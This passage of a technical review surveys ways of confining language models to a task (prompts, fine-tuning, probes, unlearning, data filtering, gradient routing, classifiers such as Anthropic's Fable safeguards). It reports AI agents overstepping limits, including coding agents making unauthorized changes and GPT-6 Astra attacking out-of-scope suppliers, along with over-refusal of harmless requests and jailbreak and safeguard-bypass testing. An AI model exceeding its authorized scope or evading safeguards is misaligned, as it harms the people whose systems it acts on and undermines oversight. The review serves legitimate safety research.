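- filling in missing text
- writing story endings
- continuing a dialogue
- computing the result of a described function, which they call program execution
- answering questions

They added school mathematics problems and general requests, such as for a recipe. They normally trained with 2,048 requests to accept and 2,048 to reject, and tested with 256 new ones of each kind.

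The three main models were Mistral-7B-Instruct, Granite-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small (7 to 8 billion parameters) and date from 2023 and 2024. The following results are for Mistral alone. In the first test, the model was allowed the first six kinds of task in the list and learned to reject program execution and mathematics. Question answering and general requests were the unseen kinds.

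| Method | Task score, 0 to 1 | Valid requests rejected | Familiar off-task kinds rejected | Unseen off-task kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 0.25 | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1% | 95% | 28% |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1% | 100% | 54% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.25 | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.46 | 7% | 100% | 54% |
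| Probe | not applicable | 19% | 100% | 91% |

The second test reversed the sets, so that program execution and mathematics were the job and the other six kinds were examples to reject.

| Method | Task score, 0 to 1 | Valid requests rejected | Familiar off-task kinds rejected | Unseen off-task kinds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 0.15 | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0% | 99% | 52% |
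| Preference training | 0.23 | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.14 | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 0.27 | 26% | 100% | 64% |
| Probe | not applicable | 4% | 100% | 93% |

Every trained method rejected nearly all off-task requests of the kinds it had trained on, but the methods differed on unseen kinds. Fine-tuning gave the best answers to permitted requests and almost never rejected one, but in the first test it stopped only 28% of unseen off-task requests, fewer than the prompt alone. The probe caught 91%, but it also rejected 19% of valid requests, which would lose a shop many customers. Circuit breakers rejected as many valid requests as the prompt did, because the first part of their loss preserves how the model already treats valid requests. These averages cover only a few kinds of task and vary a good deal. The 79% average for circuit breakers, for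 example, has a spread of 23 percentage points either way.

### Why variety in the examples matters

In the first test, training included only two kinds of off-task request, both involving calculation. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse calculations and answer everything else. In the second test, training included six kinds of request to refuse, and the model's rejection rate for kinds not included in training rose to 52%, although the permitted tasks had also changed.

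In a separate experiment, Yunis and colleagues kept the number of rejected examples constant but spread them over more kinds of task. As the variety increased, fine-tuned models became much better at rejecting kinds of task they hadn't seen. Circuit breakers did relatively well with little variety and sometimes got worse with more, perhaps because it is hard to turn many different representations away from their old directions at once. The number of examples mattered less, and some methods worked with as few as 128.

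A set of examples to reject partly shares a blocklist's weakness, because its author has to think of the right kinds of examples. Unlike a blocklist, a model generalizes from its examples, but the developer doesn't know in advance how far it will generalize. The same uncertainty affects alignment training in general.

The researchers also trained a model to do a narrower task, which was to summarize news and refuse to summarize anything else. Most methods worked if the training data included requests for other kinds of summaries that the model should refuse. Without those examples, circuit breakers and probes worked best.

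### Changes inside the model, and tests under attack

The researchers compared Mistral's representations of the same requests before and after training with each method. Fine-tuning and preference training changed only the representations of the last tokens in a request. Circuit breakers changed representations throughout the request, though less for unseen kinds of request than for familiar ones. Yunis and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning leaves "cracks" because the later layers still receive the same representations of most of the request as before. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove that the unchanged representations cause the failures.

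The results of the attack tests fit the explanation. The researchers assumed a user who could edit only the request. They added misleading instructions, put the request after an acceptable exchange, disguised it, or had another model search for a wording that worked. The prompt alone and fine-tuning did poorly. The probe and circuit breakers, with or without prior fine-tuning, did better, though the probe again tended to reject valid requests. No method was close to perfect. One disguise got past all of them, but the model's replies to it were mostly meaningless, so not every recorded failure would have helped an attacker.

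Circuit breakers were also hard to set up. Small changes in training length made a large difference, and the best layers to target varied from model to model. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend fine-tuning and probes unless a developer has only a narrow range of examples to reject.

In an experiment they describe as quite small, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues found a similar pattern in two smaller Llama models that they tried to limit to science and technology questions. Prompts had only a weak effect, fine-tuning helped modestly, and probes distinguished questions on those subjects from other questions more than 90% of the time.

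### Learning a topic without examples to reject

A method from May 2026 avoids the problem of choosing what to reject by learning only from permitted text. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, use sparse autoencoders. These are networks that break a model's representation down into a few active features out of many thousands, and people can often put a name to a feature, such as "financial reporting". For each layer $\ell$ of the model, the method notes the set $A_\ell$ of the ten strongest features. From permitted texts it learns $p_\ell(j \mid i)$, an estimate of how often feature $j$ follows feature $i$ from one layer to the next. A new text then gets a score at each layer, averaged over all hundred pairs of features:

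$$\text{score}_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left\{-\log p_\ell(j \mid i) \,:\, i \in A_{\ell-1},\ j \in A_\ell\right\}$$

Rare transitions raise the score because they have low probabilities. If the average score over all layers is high, the text is probably off topic, and the software can reject it. Like a probe, this gate leaves the model unchanged.

Shaheen and Mendelson tested it on Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random off-topic text scores higher than a random permitted one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On news articles sorted into four subjects, the smaller model reached 0.88 to 0.98, while a baseline that compares the original model with a fine-tuned copy reached 0.73 to 0.82. On most of the other data sets, the baseline did as well or better.

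The gate did worst on a set of short requests with 150 narrowly defined purposes, where the smaller model scored 0.74. Catching 95% of off-topic requests there would have meant rejecting 83% of valid ones. Many of the purposes activated the same features, so the method could not distinguish them. Some of the mistakes in the news test were reasonable. For example, a gate trained on business news accepted technology articles about company profits, as a human editor might have. The tests used ordinary texts, not requests disguised to look permitted.

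### Results on newer and larger models

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well newer models keep to a job described only in a system prompt. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for medical appointments and one for bank customers. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden tasks, supplied a standard refusal, and gave examples. They then asked each assistant valid questions, 3,351 unrelated exam questions, and the same exam questions after another model had rewritten them to look like part of the assistant's job. The table shows some of the English results.

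| Model | Valid questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
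| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The best models of 2025 did far better with a prompt alone than Mistral-7B did in the scoping study. The tests and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but much of the weakness of prompts in the older study probably came from the models it used. Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, since a Qwen-3 model with 235 billion parameters still answered most disguised questions. Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't explain it either, since reasoning raised one Qwen-3 model's refusal rate on disguised questions from 24% to 93% but lowered another's from 17% to 4%.

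Even the high scores come from a mild test, because the disguised questions suited each assistant's job but nobody adjusted them to a particular model after seeing it refuse. When Lei and colleagues altered requests further, both ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered questions outside their assigned jobs.

Models were also more likely to answer off-topic questions after they had already answered one. In a test of five open models acting as a personnel department's assistant, each model first answered a disguised off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions then fell from 99.6% to 53%.

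Prompts can partly fix this. Lei and colleagues added a sentence after each user message instructing the model to go back to its system prompt. Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted almost as many valid questions as before. The same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse over 40% of valid questions, so developers have to test such a fix on the model they plan to use.

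### Agents that know their limits

An agent's task has limits on actions as well as on subjects. A programmer who asks a coding agent to tidy up one folder doesn't want it to delete files in another, but may not think to say so. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the effect of stating such limits. Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code each carried out 128 tasks. Given the original requests, they made changes that the user had not authorized in 13, 54 and 24 tasks respectively. When the requests also stated what was in scope, no agent even proposed such a change. Many of the original violations therefore probably came from vague requests.

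Agents in *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) had a stronger reason to break the rules, because none of the 30 security tests could be completed without breaking a stated limit. In one test, the agent had to check whether an ordinary helpdesk account could read a restricted ticket, without changing who owned any ticket. The agent could read the ticket only by reassigning it, so the right result was to stop and report failure.

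The eight models kept to their limits in 34% to 87% of runs. These figures are probably somewhat too low, because the model that judged the runs sometimes flagged violations that a human expert did not. More able models were not consistently better or worse at keeping to the limits. Claude Opus 4.8 completed more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6 when there were no limits, and it also kept to the limits more often, in 70% of runs compared with 34%. The model that kept to its limits most often completed only 12% of the tasks even without limits, so it may often have complied because it didn't get far enough in the task to break them.

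Whether the limits came in a casual message or a formal document with numbered rules made no consistent difference. In 46 runs, the agent obtained the secret by a forbidden action and then did not hand it in. Caldwell and colleagues often saw agents recognize at that point that they had gone too far, but on a client's real system the forbidden action would already have happened.

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested the written equivalent of an allowlist. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had sometimes attacked software suppliers that were not among its assigned targets. The researchers added one line to its instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The attacks became much rarer but did not stop. In some runs the model attacked a target it had just classified as out of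 scope, so misunderstanding the limits can't explain all of the attacks.

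## Removing abilities instead of refusing to use them

GPT-6 Astra could attack a supplier it had just classified as out of scope because it still had the skills to do so. If a model has never learned a task, or has really lost the ability to do it, no prompt will get the model to do it. A shop assistant model without programming ability would understand questions about orders but be unable to write code, somewhat as Starlark has no way to open a file.

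### Telling "won't" from "can't"

A model that declines to write a sorting program may give the same answer as one that can't write it. To tell them apart, researchers use a relearning attack, in which they train the model further on examples of the missing task and measure how quickly the ability comes back. They usually compare the result with a model trained from the start without material on the task. If the ability returns after little training by comparison, it was probably there all along.

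Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain traces of an ability that its outputs don't show. They trained one small model, with 100 million parameters, on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until the two gave almost identical outputs, even on Korean text. When both models were trained further on Korean, the originally bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only one, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the originally bilingual model's weights must have kept something of its Korean.

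Most of this research concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. A shop's customers can't retrain its assistant, but the shop can still learn something from testing whether the model resists retraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier arguments that a model which resists many kinds of tampering probably lacks the internal mechanisms for the task, in which case clever prompts shouldn't elicit the ability either. But a failed attack proves little, as Anderson observed about hired intruders.

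### Unlearning after training

Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights to remove something. The crudest method runs training in reverse on the unwanted text, so that the model gets worse at predicting it. A more careful and widely used one is Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Like circuit breakers, it works on the model's internal vectors. It minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{unwanted}}\lVert \phi_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{other}}\lVert \phi_\theta(t) - \phi_{\text{ref}}(t) \rVert_2^2$$

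Here $\phi_\theta(t)$ is the vector that one chosen layer produces for token $t$, and $\phi_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the vector that layer produced in the original model. The first term pushes the vectors for unwanted text toward a fixed random direction $u$, and $c$ sets how far. The second term keeps the vectors for all other text close to the original model's, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

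In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three recent open models, using a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons on which guessing scores 25%. On Qwen3.5, which has 35 billion parameters, reversed training brought the score down to chance but also ruined the model's general knowledge. Another method, RMU, lowered the score from 83.2% to 44.1% with no loss on MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the RMU-treated model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with the life sciences removed. The score rose to 78.3%, so most of the knowledge came back even though nobody had tried to restore it.

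Circuit breakers also quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. Both results suggest that these methods mostly hide knowledge.

Unlearning also works poorly for a single-purpose assistant. Delcourt and colleagues object that it protects only against what a developer can anticipate and specify. The shop would have to make its assistant unlearn programming, then recipes, then legal advice, and would still block only the topics it had thought to list.

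### Filtering the training data

A developer can instead leave the unwanted material out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In the stricter version, it removed all the flagged documents, which made up between 8% and 9% of the total. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed some of them and put harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

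A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On the public test, always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone, and made a second version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models scored at chance on that version and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

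The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subject, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider this a large amount of fine-tuning in absolute terms, and each attack took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good training text may be the greater obstacle for an attacker, since the set they used and its related tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also tried teaching the models false facts about the subject, but this had no clear added benefit and often raised the models' scores on tests of the subject.

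Removing whole documents from the training data discards useful text when only a sentence in each is unwanted, and it misses unwanted sentences in the documents that are kept. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In one variant, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them, and in the other, a placeholder replaces them.

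Replacing medical tokens with a placeholder left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with the size of the model. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. Models trained this way learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, despite their lack of medical knowledge.

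Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went beyond filtering by mixing reversed training on medical text into ordinary training on filtered data. To match an unfiltered model, their billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained only on filtered data. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at predicting the text they wanted to keep.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) questions what such figures prove. Two networks can compute exactly the same outputs from differently arranged weights, and the arrangement affects how fast further training changes them. Rearranging the weights of O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model took little compute and reproduced the apparent resistance of the filtered one. The paper concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance once the effect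 of weight arrangement is taken into account.

If that is right, slow relearning is weaker evidence of ignorance than it seems, because a model can be slow to learn a subject for reasons unrelated to what it knows. The same doubt applies to the gain that Glarou and Jaggi report. But filtered models also do badly on the removed subject before anyone retrains them, and the critique doesn't weaken that evidence that filtering works.

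Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for inclinations. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic text, and found that they didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suspect that a model can pick up rudeness or compliance from almost anything, whereas precise facts come from a few documents. Filtering is therefore unlikely to stop the shop's assistant from requesting a 5,000-dollar refund, since that takes no special knowledge.

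### Putting knowledge where it can be deleted

Filtering depends on labels, and nobody can label billions of documents perfectly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed letting the model learn the unwanted material, but only in a part of the network reserved for it. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, which specifies how to adjust every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, depending on the example, to confine the unwanted material to the reserved part. The developer deletes that part after training.

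Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method and used it to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia:

1. In each layer they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which pass information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 other internal units.
2. When the model read an article labeled as biology, only the reserved part learned from it.
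3. For some articles on other subjects, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learned to manage without it.
4. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual.
5. At the end they set the reserved weights to zero.

They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an ordinary model, the same number as a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science. The original data contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology, so the model had to relearn much of the subject. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million. The method took about 5% more computing during training to reach the same general knowledge.

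The method still works when some labels are missing because, once the reserved part begins to specialize, it also stores most of what the model learns from unlabeled examples. In a smaller test, Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The remaining network learned only as much from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary network would have learned from about one million.

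In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with a separate removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The software running the model can switch each module on or off, so one round of training gives 16 combinations. A provider could offer virology only to customers who need it. Roland and colleagues present this as an application of least privilege. It's also partly an architectural restriction, because the model doesn't control which modules run.

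They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters. At every size, switching off modules worked nearly as well as filtering, and the gap between removed and retained subjects widened as models grew. When only half the data was labeled, switching off modules removed more than filtering did. It left a model with 800 million parameters as good at the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. General performance stayed close to normal. But their relearning test was light, using about half a million tokens per subject, little more than 1% of what the 800-million-parameter model had seen in training.

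All of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin and colleagues tried to get the same effect in finished mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. They added eight experts to every layer, trained the router to send text about the hazardous subject to them, and deleted them before release. Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5's score on the biology test only to 62.9%, so they followed it with a light round of RMU. The table shows scores on that test, and its fine-tuning entries refer to ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens.

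| Model | Original | Experts deleted, then RMU | The same model after fine-tuning | Fine-tuned before the final deletion | RMU alone, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% | 60.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the fifth column, where the developer put the extra experts back for the fine-tuning, so that they absorbed any returning knowledge, and then deleted them again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts, so only the fourth column applies. That person would recover much of the knowledge without trying, although less than with RMU alone. The method also lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, more than half of this kind of loss was in biology and health subjects.

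### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues' third model, which learned by imitation from random weights, suggests another method, which is to distill a model after it has unlearned a skill. In distillation, a new model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). A teacher that has unlearned Korean produces hardly any for the student to copy, and the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights, where some knowledge of Korean may remain hidden. Lee and colleagues tried this with Korean in one model and with multiplication and division in another. The students relearned the missing skill much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as models trained on filtered data.

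Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher and repairing it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

The method multiplies the weights by $1-\alpha$ and replaces the missing fraction $\alpha$ with random noise $N$, scaled by $\beta$. At $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1 the model starts again from random weights. Distillation then restores the wanted skills. More damage made the removal more durable, but the repair took more computing. At the strongest setting, the small models resisted relearning as well as models trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

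The results were less clear when Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous knowledge from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The model relearned the knowledge more slowly, but its MMLU score fell by 4.88% on average, and some competing methods offered a similar trade-off. They suspect that they repaired the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. Many companies already distill their models to make them cheaper to run, so unlearning something first would add little cost for them.

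### Keeping only what the job needs

In the methods described so far, the developer names something to remove. Hernandez instead argues for passive scoping in *On Passive-Scoping as a method for Large Language Model Robustness to Jailbreaks*, a 2025 MIT thesis. The developer specifies the knowledge and abilities to keep, and the method restricts everything else by default. Because this is an allowlist, developers don't have to foresee every attack and every unwanted ability. Hernandez implemented it by applying filters to an already trained model. The filters are based on sparse autoencoders, which Shaheen and Mendelson's topic gate also uses. They increased safety compared with prompts and LoRA fine-tuning, but Hernandez writes that they "leave room for improvements".

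A deeper obstacle may be that a network has to learn broader skills before it can learn a narrow one. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by giving small networks strings of ones and zeros. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to determine whether four particular digits contained an odd or even number of ones. In a fifth task, it had to do the same for all 16 of those digits together.

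Of 40 networks that trained only on the fifth task, none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training also included the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, probably because they first worked out the four small answers and then only had to combine them. An assistant for orders may likewise need training on much more than text about orders to understand a rambling complaint. Michaud and colleagues warn that their task is contrived, and that people do build some narrow systems from narrow data. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to be trained on internet text.

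The alternative is to train a network broadly and then remove the abilities it doesn't need, but skills don't sit in separate parts of a network. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of these digit tasks, then removed as many neurons as they could while preserving performance on one family. With a little retraining, they could often partly recover the ability to do the other. Extra training that pushed whole neurons toward zero solved this in the small networks. They also tried to narrow a Llama model with a billion parameters to Python code. After some retraining, removing parts at random worked about as well as removing the parts that seemed least relevant to Python. Cutting down the large model was still more efficient than training a small Python model from scratch. They didn't measure what else the reduced model could do, so removing parts may not have narrowed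 its abilities much.

Gradient routing lets a developer who plans for it from the start confine knowledge of a subject to its own part of the network. But Roland and colleagues expect that a clean separation may be impossible where unwanted abilities overlap heavily with wanted ones. There is therefore much better evidence that developers can remove one named subject from a general model than that they can reduce a general model to one job.

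### When the input supplies what is missing

Removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop it from using knowledge that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about the subject they had filtered out. Each question was based on the summary of a scientific paper. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one. Shilov and colleagues expect the same weakness in their method. A model with a search tool could find the missing text itself.

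The models could do this because filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read and reason. A shop's chatbot that had never seen Python might manage a simple program if a customer pasted in a short manual, though using another chatbot would be easier. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar point about search. If a tool can find the dangerous text, a person usually can too, so the model adds less.

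Adding circuit breakers to the filtered models made them fail these questions even when they were given the answer. But when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the summary, all of their defenses failed, alone or in combination. The researchers suggest that filtered models' ability to use information they are given might be useful when a model stays on its provider's own servers. The provider could train the model without the sensitive material and let it consult a separate database only for trusted users.

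## Classifiers placed around the model

A provider that runs a model on its own servers can leave the model's abilities alone and check what goes in and out with a classifier, a separate program that reads each request and each answer and either passes or blocks it. The online shop could use one to pass questions about orders and block everything else, without retraining its assistant. Most classifiers read only text, so the shop could use one even with a model whose internal vectors it can't see.

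### Outside the model, but trained

A classifier is part of the system around the model, and every exchange goes through it, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. If the classifier blocks an answer, the surrounding software withholds it, whatever the model wrote.

But Anderson also wanted a monitor small enough to analyze completely, and most of these classifiers are language models, which are too large for that. They learn from examples what to block, so they share the main weakness of a trained restriction. They may misclassify wording unlike their training examples, and nobody can prove that they won't.

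The separation still helps because an attacker has to get the model to write the forbidden text and the classifier to pass it. The developer can also retrain the classifier without changing the model.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system meant to keep Anthropic's models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Both train on examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, which language models write using a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. To change the policy, developers rewrite the rules and generate new examples.

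Human testers spent over 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most of a set of forbidden questions. None of them found one, but the early version they attacked refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Sharma and colleagues tested a later version with machine-written attacks, which succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% against an unguarded model. This later version refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model.

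### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the older design again in *Constitutional Classifiers++* and found weaknesses that arose because neither classifier processed the request and the answer together. They replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in light of the request. This took 50% more compute because a larger model now processed the answers.

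The final system splits the work into two stages to reduce computation. A probe inside the guarded model checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two scores. The probe can raise many false alarms because it only passes exchanges on for a closer check. In a month's trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

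The researchers paid people to try to make each system answer eight forbidden questions. They counted an attack strategy as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk finds | Classifier cost, relative to older design | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
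| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 strategies that beat the older design worked on all eight questions, and testers needed an average of 27 hours to find them. Testers found one such strategy against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The paid testers found none against the two-stage systems, but experts outside the bounty program found some against the version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system.

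The final design would add less than 1% to the cost of running a model if the older one still added about 23%. The gain in robustness is less certain because there were so few high-risk finds. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four, so the single find against the final system may be partly luck. The systems also protected different models.

The refusal rates are averages over all users, most of whom never ask about anything close to weapons, so a chemist would probably see more refusals. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe, used on its own, flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

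### One model offered as Fable and Mythos

Anthropic now uses classifiers to sell one model in two versions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced both on November 9, at the same price. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is for approved organizations and researchers. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive for Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

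Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists what Fable's classifiers are meant to catch. When they block a request, a less capable model usually answers it, and the user sees a notice.

| Type of request | Response |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Claude Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much of the biology that could serve good or harmful ends, such as virology and drug design | Claude Opus 5 answers |
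| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Claude Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Nobody answers |

Developers who use Fable through its API have to set up this switching themselves. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user never typed can cause a block.

Switching makes a wrong block less harmful, since the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one. It also seems to work. Anthropic reported that Fable 5, released in June, did about as well on cybersecurity tests as Opus 4.8, the model that took over its blocked requests. Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, did far better than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development. The classifiers may barely affect performance outside the restricted areas. In a test of scientific research tasks reported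 on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

### Where Anthropic sets the line

When Anthropic explained Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, it divided requests into four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as ransomware: the classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as testing a company's defenses by breaking in: they should block this too, because they can't tell who has permission.
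- **Low-risk dual use**, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find: they block a large fraction.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging: they should allow it, but sometimes block it by mistake.

Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution and calls these requests a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more requests from honest users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

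Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the breach was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It also trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on June 30.

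The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, much as Stinner's patches to pysandbox had removed features that harmless scripts used. But a classifier's developers can sometimes undo such losses. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that its staff rewrote the constitution with more detail about harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Professional work in fields such as virology still goes to the weaker model.

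Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it also trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. If the classifiers miss an attack, the consequences could be serious, because Fable has all of Mythos's abilities. In Roland and colleagues' modular models, by contrast, the software can switch off the part that holds the relevant knowledge.

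### Who gets Mythos

Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels of access:

| Level | Who can apply | Purpose | Default limit on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organizations | Work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks | None for organizations |
| Red Team | Organizations | Authorized attacks that test defenses | 75 |
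| Specialized | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 |

Some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level. Approved users may still run into mistaken blocks. Life scientists apply through a separate program.

A company on Anthropic's enterprise plan can assign each level to particular roles, and Anthropic advises treating this access like any other privileged access. Assigning levels by role follows the principle of least privilege. It also means the classifier doesn't have to decide whether a penetration test is legitimate, which depends largely on who is doing it and with whose permission. The wording of a request can't reliably show either. Anthropic's staff can check documents once, and ordinary software can then check which account a request came from.

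### Off-topic filters

Fable's classifiers block a few subjects and allow the rest. The shop instead needs a filter that allows only one subject. Shaheen and Mendelson's topic gate works this way.

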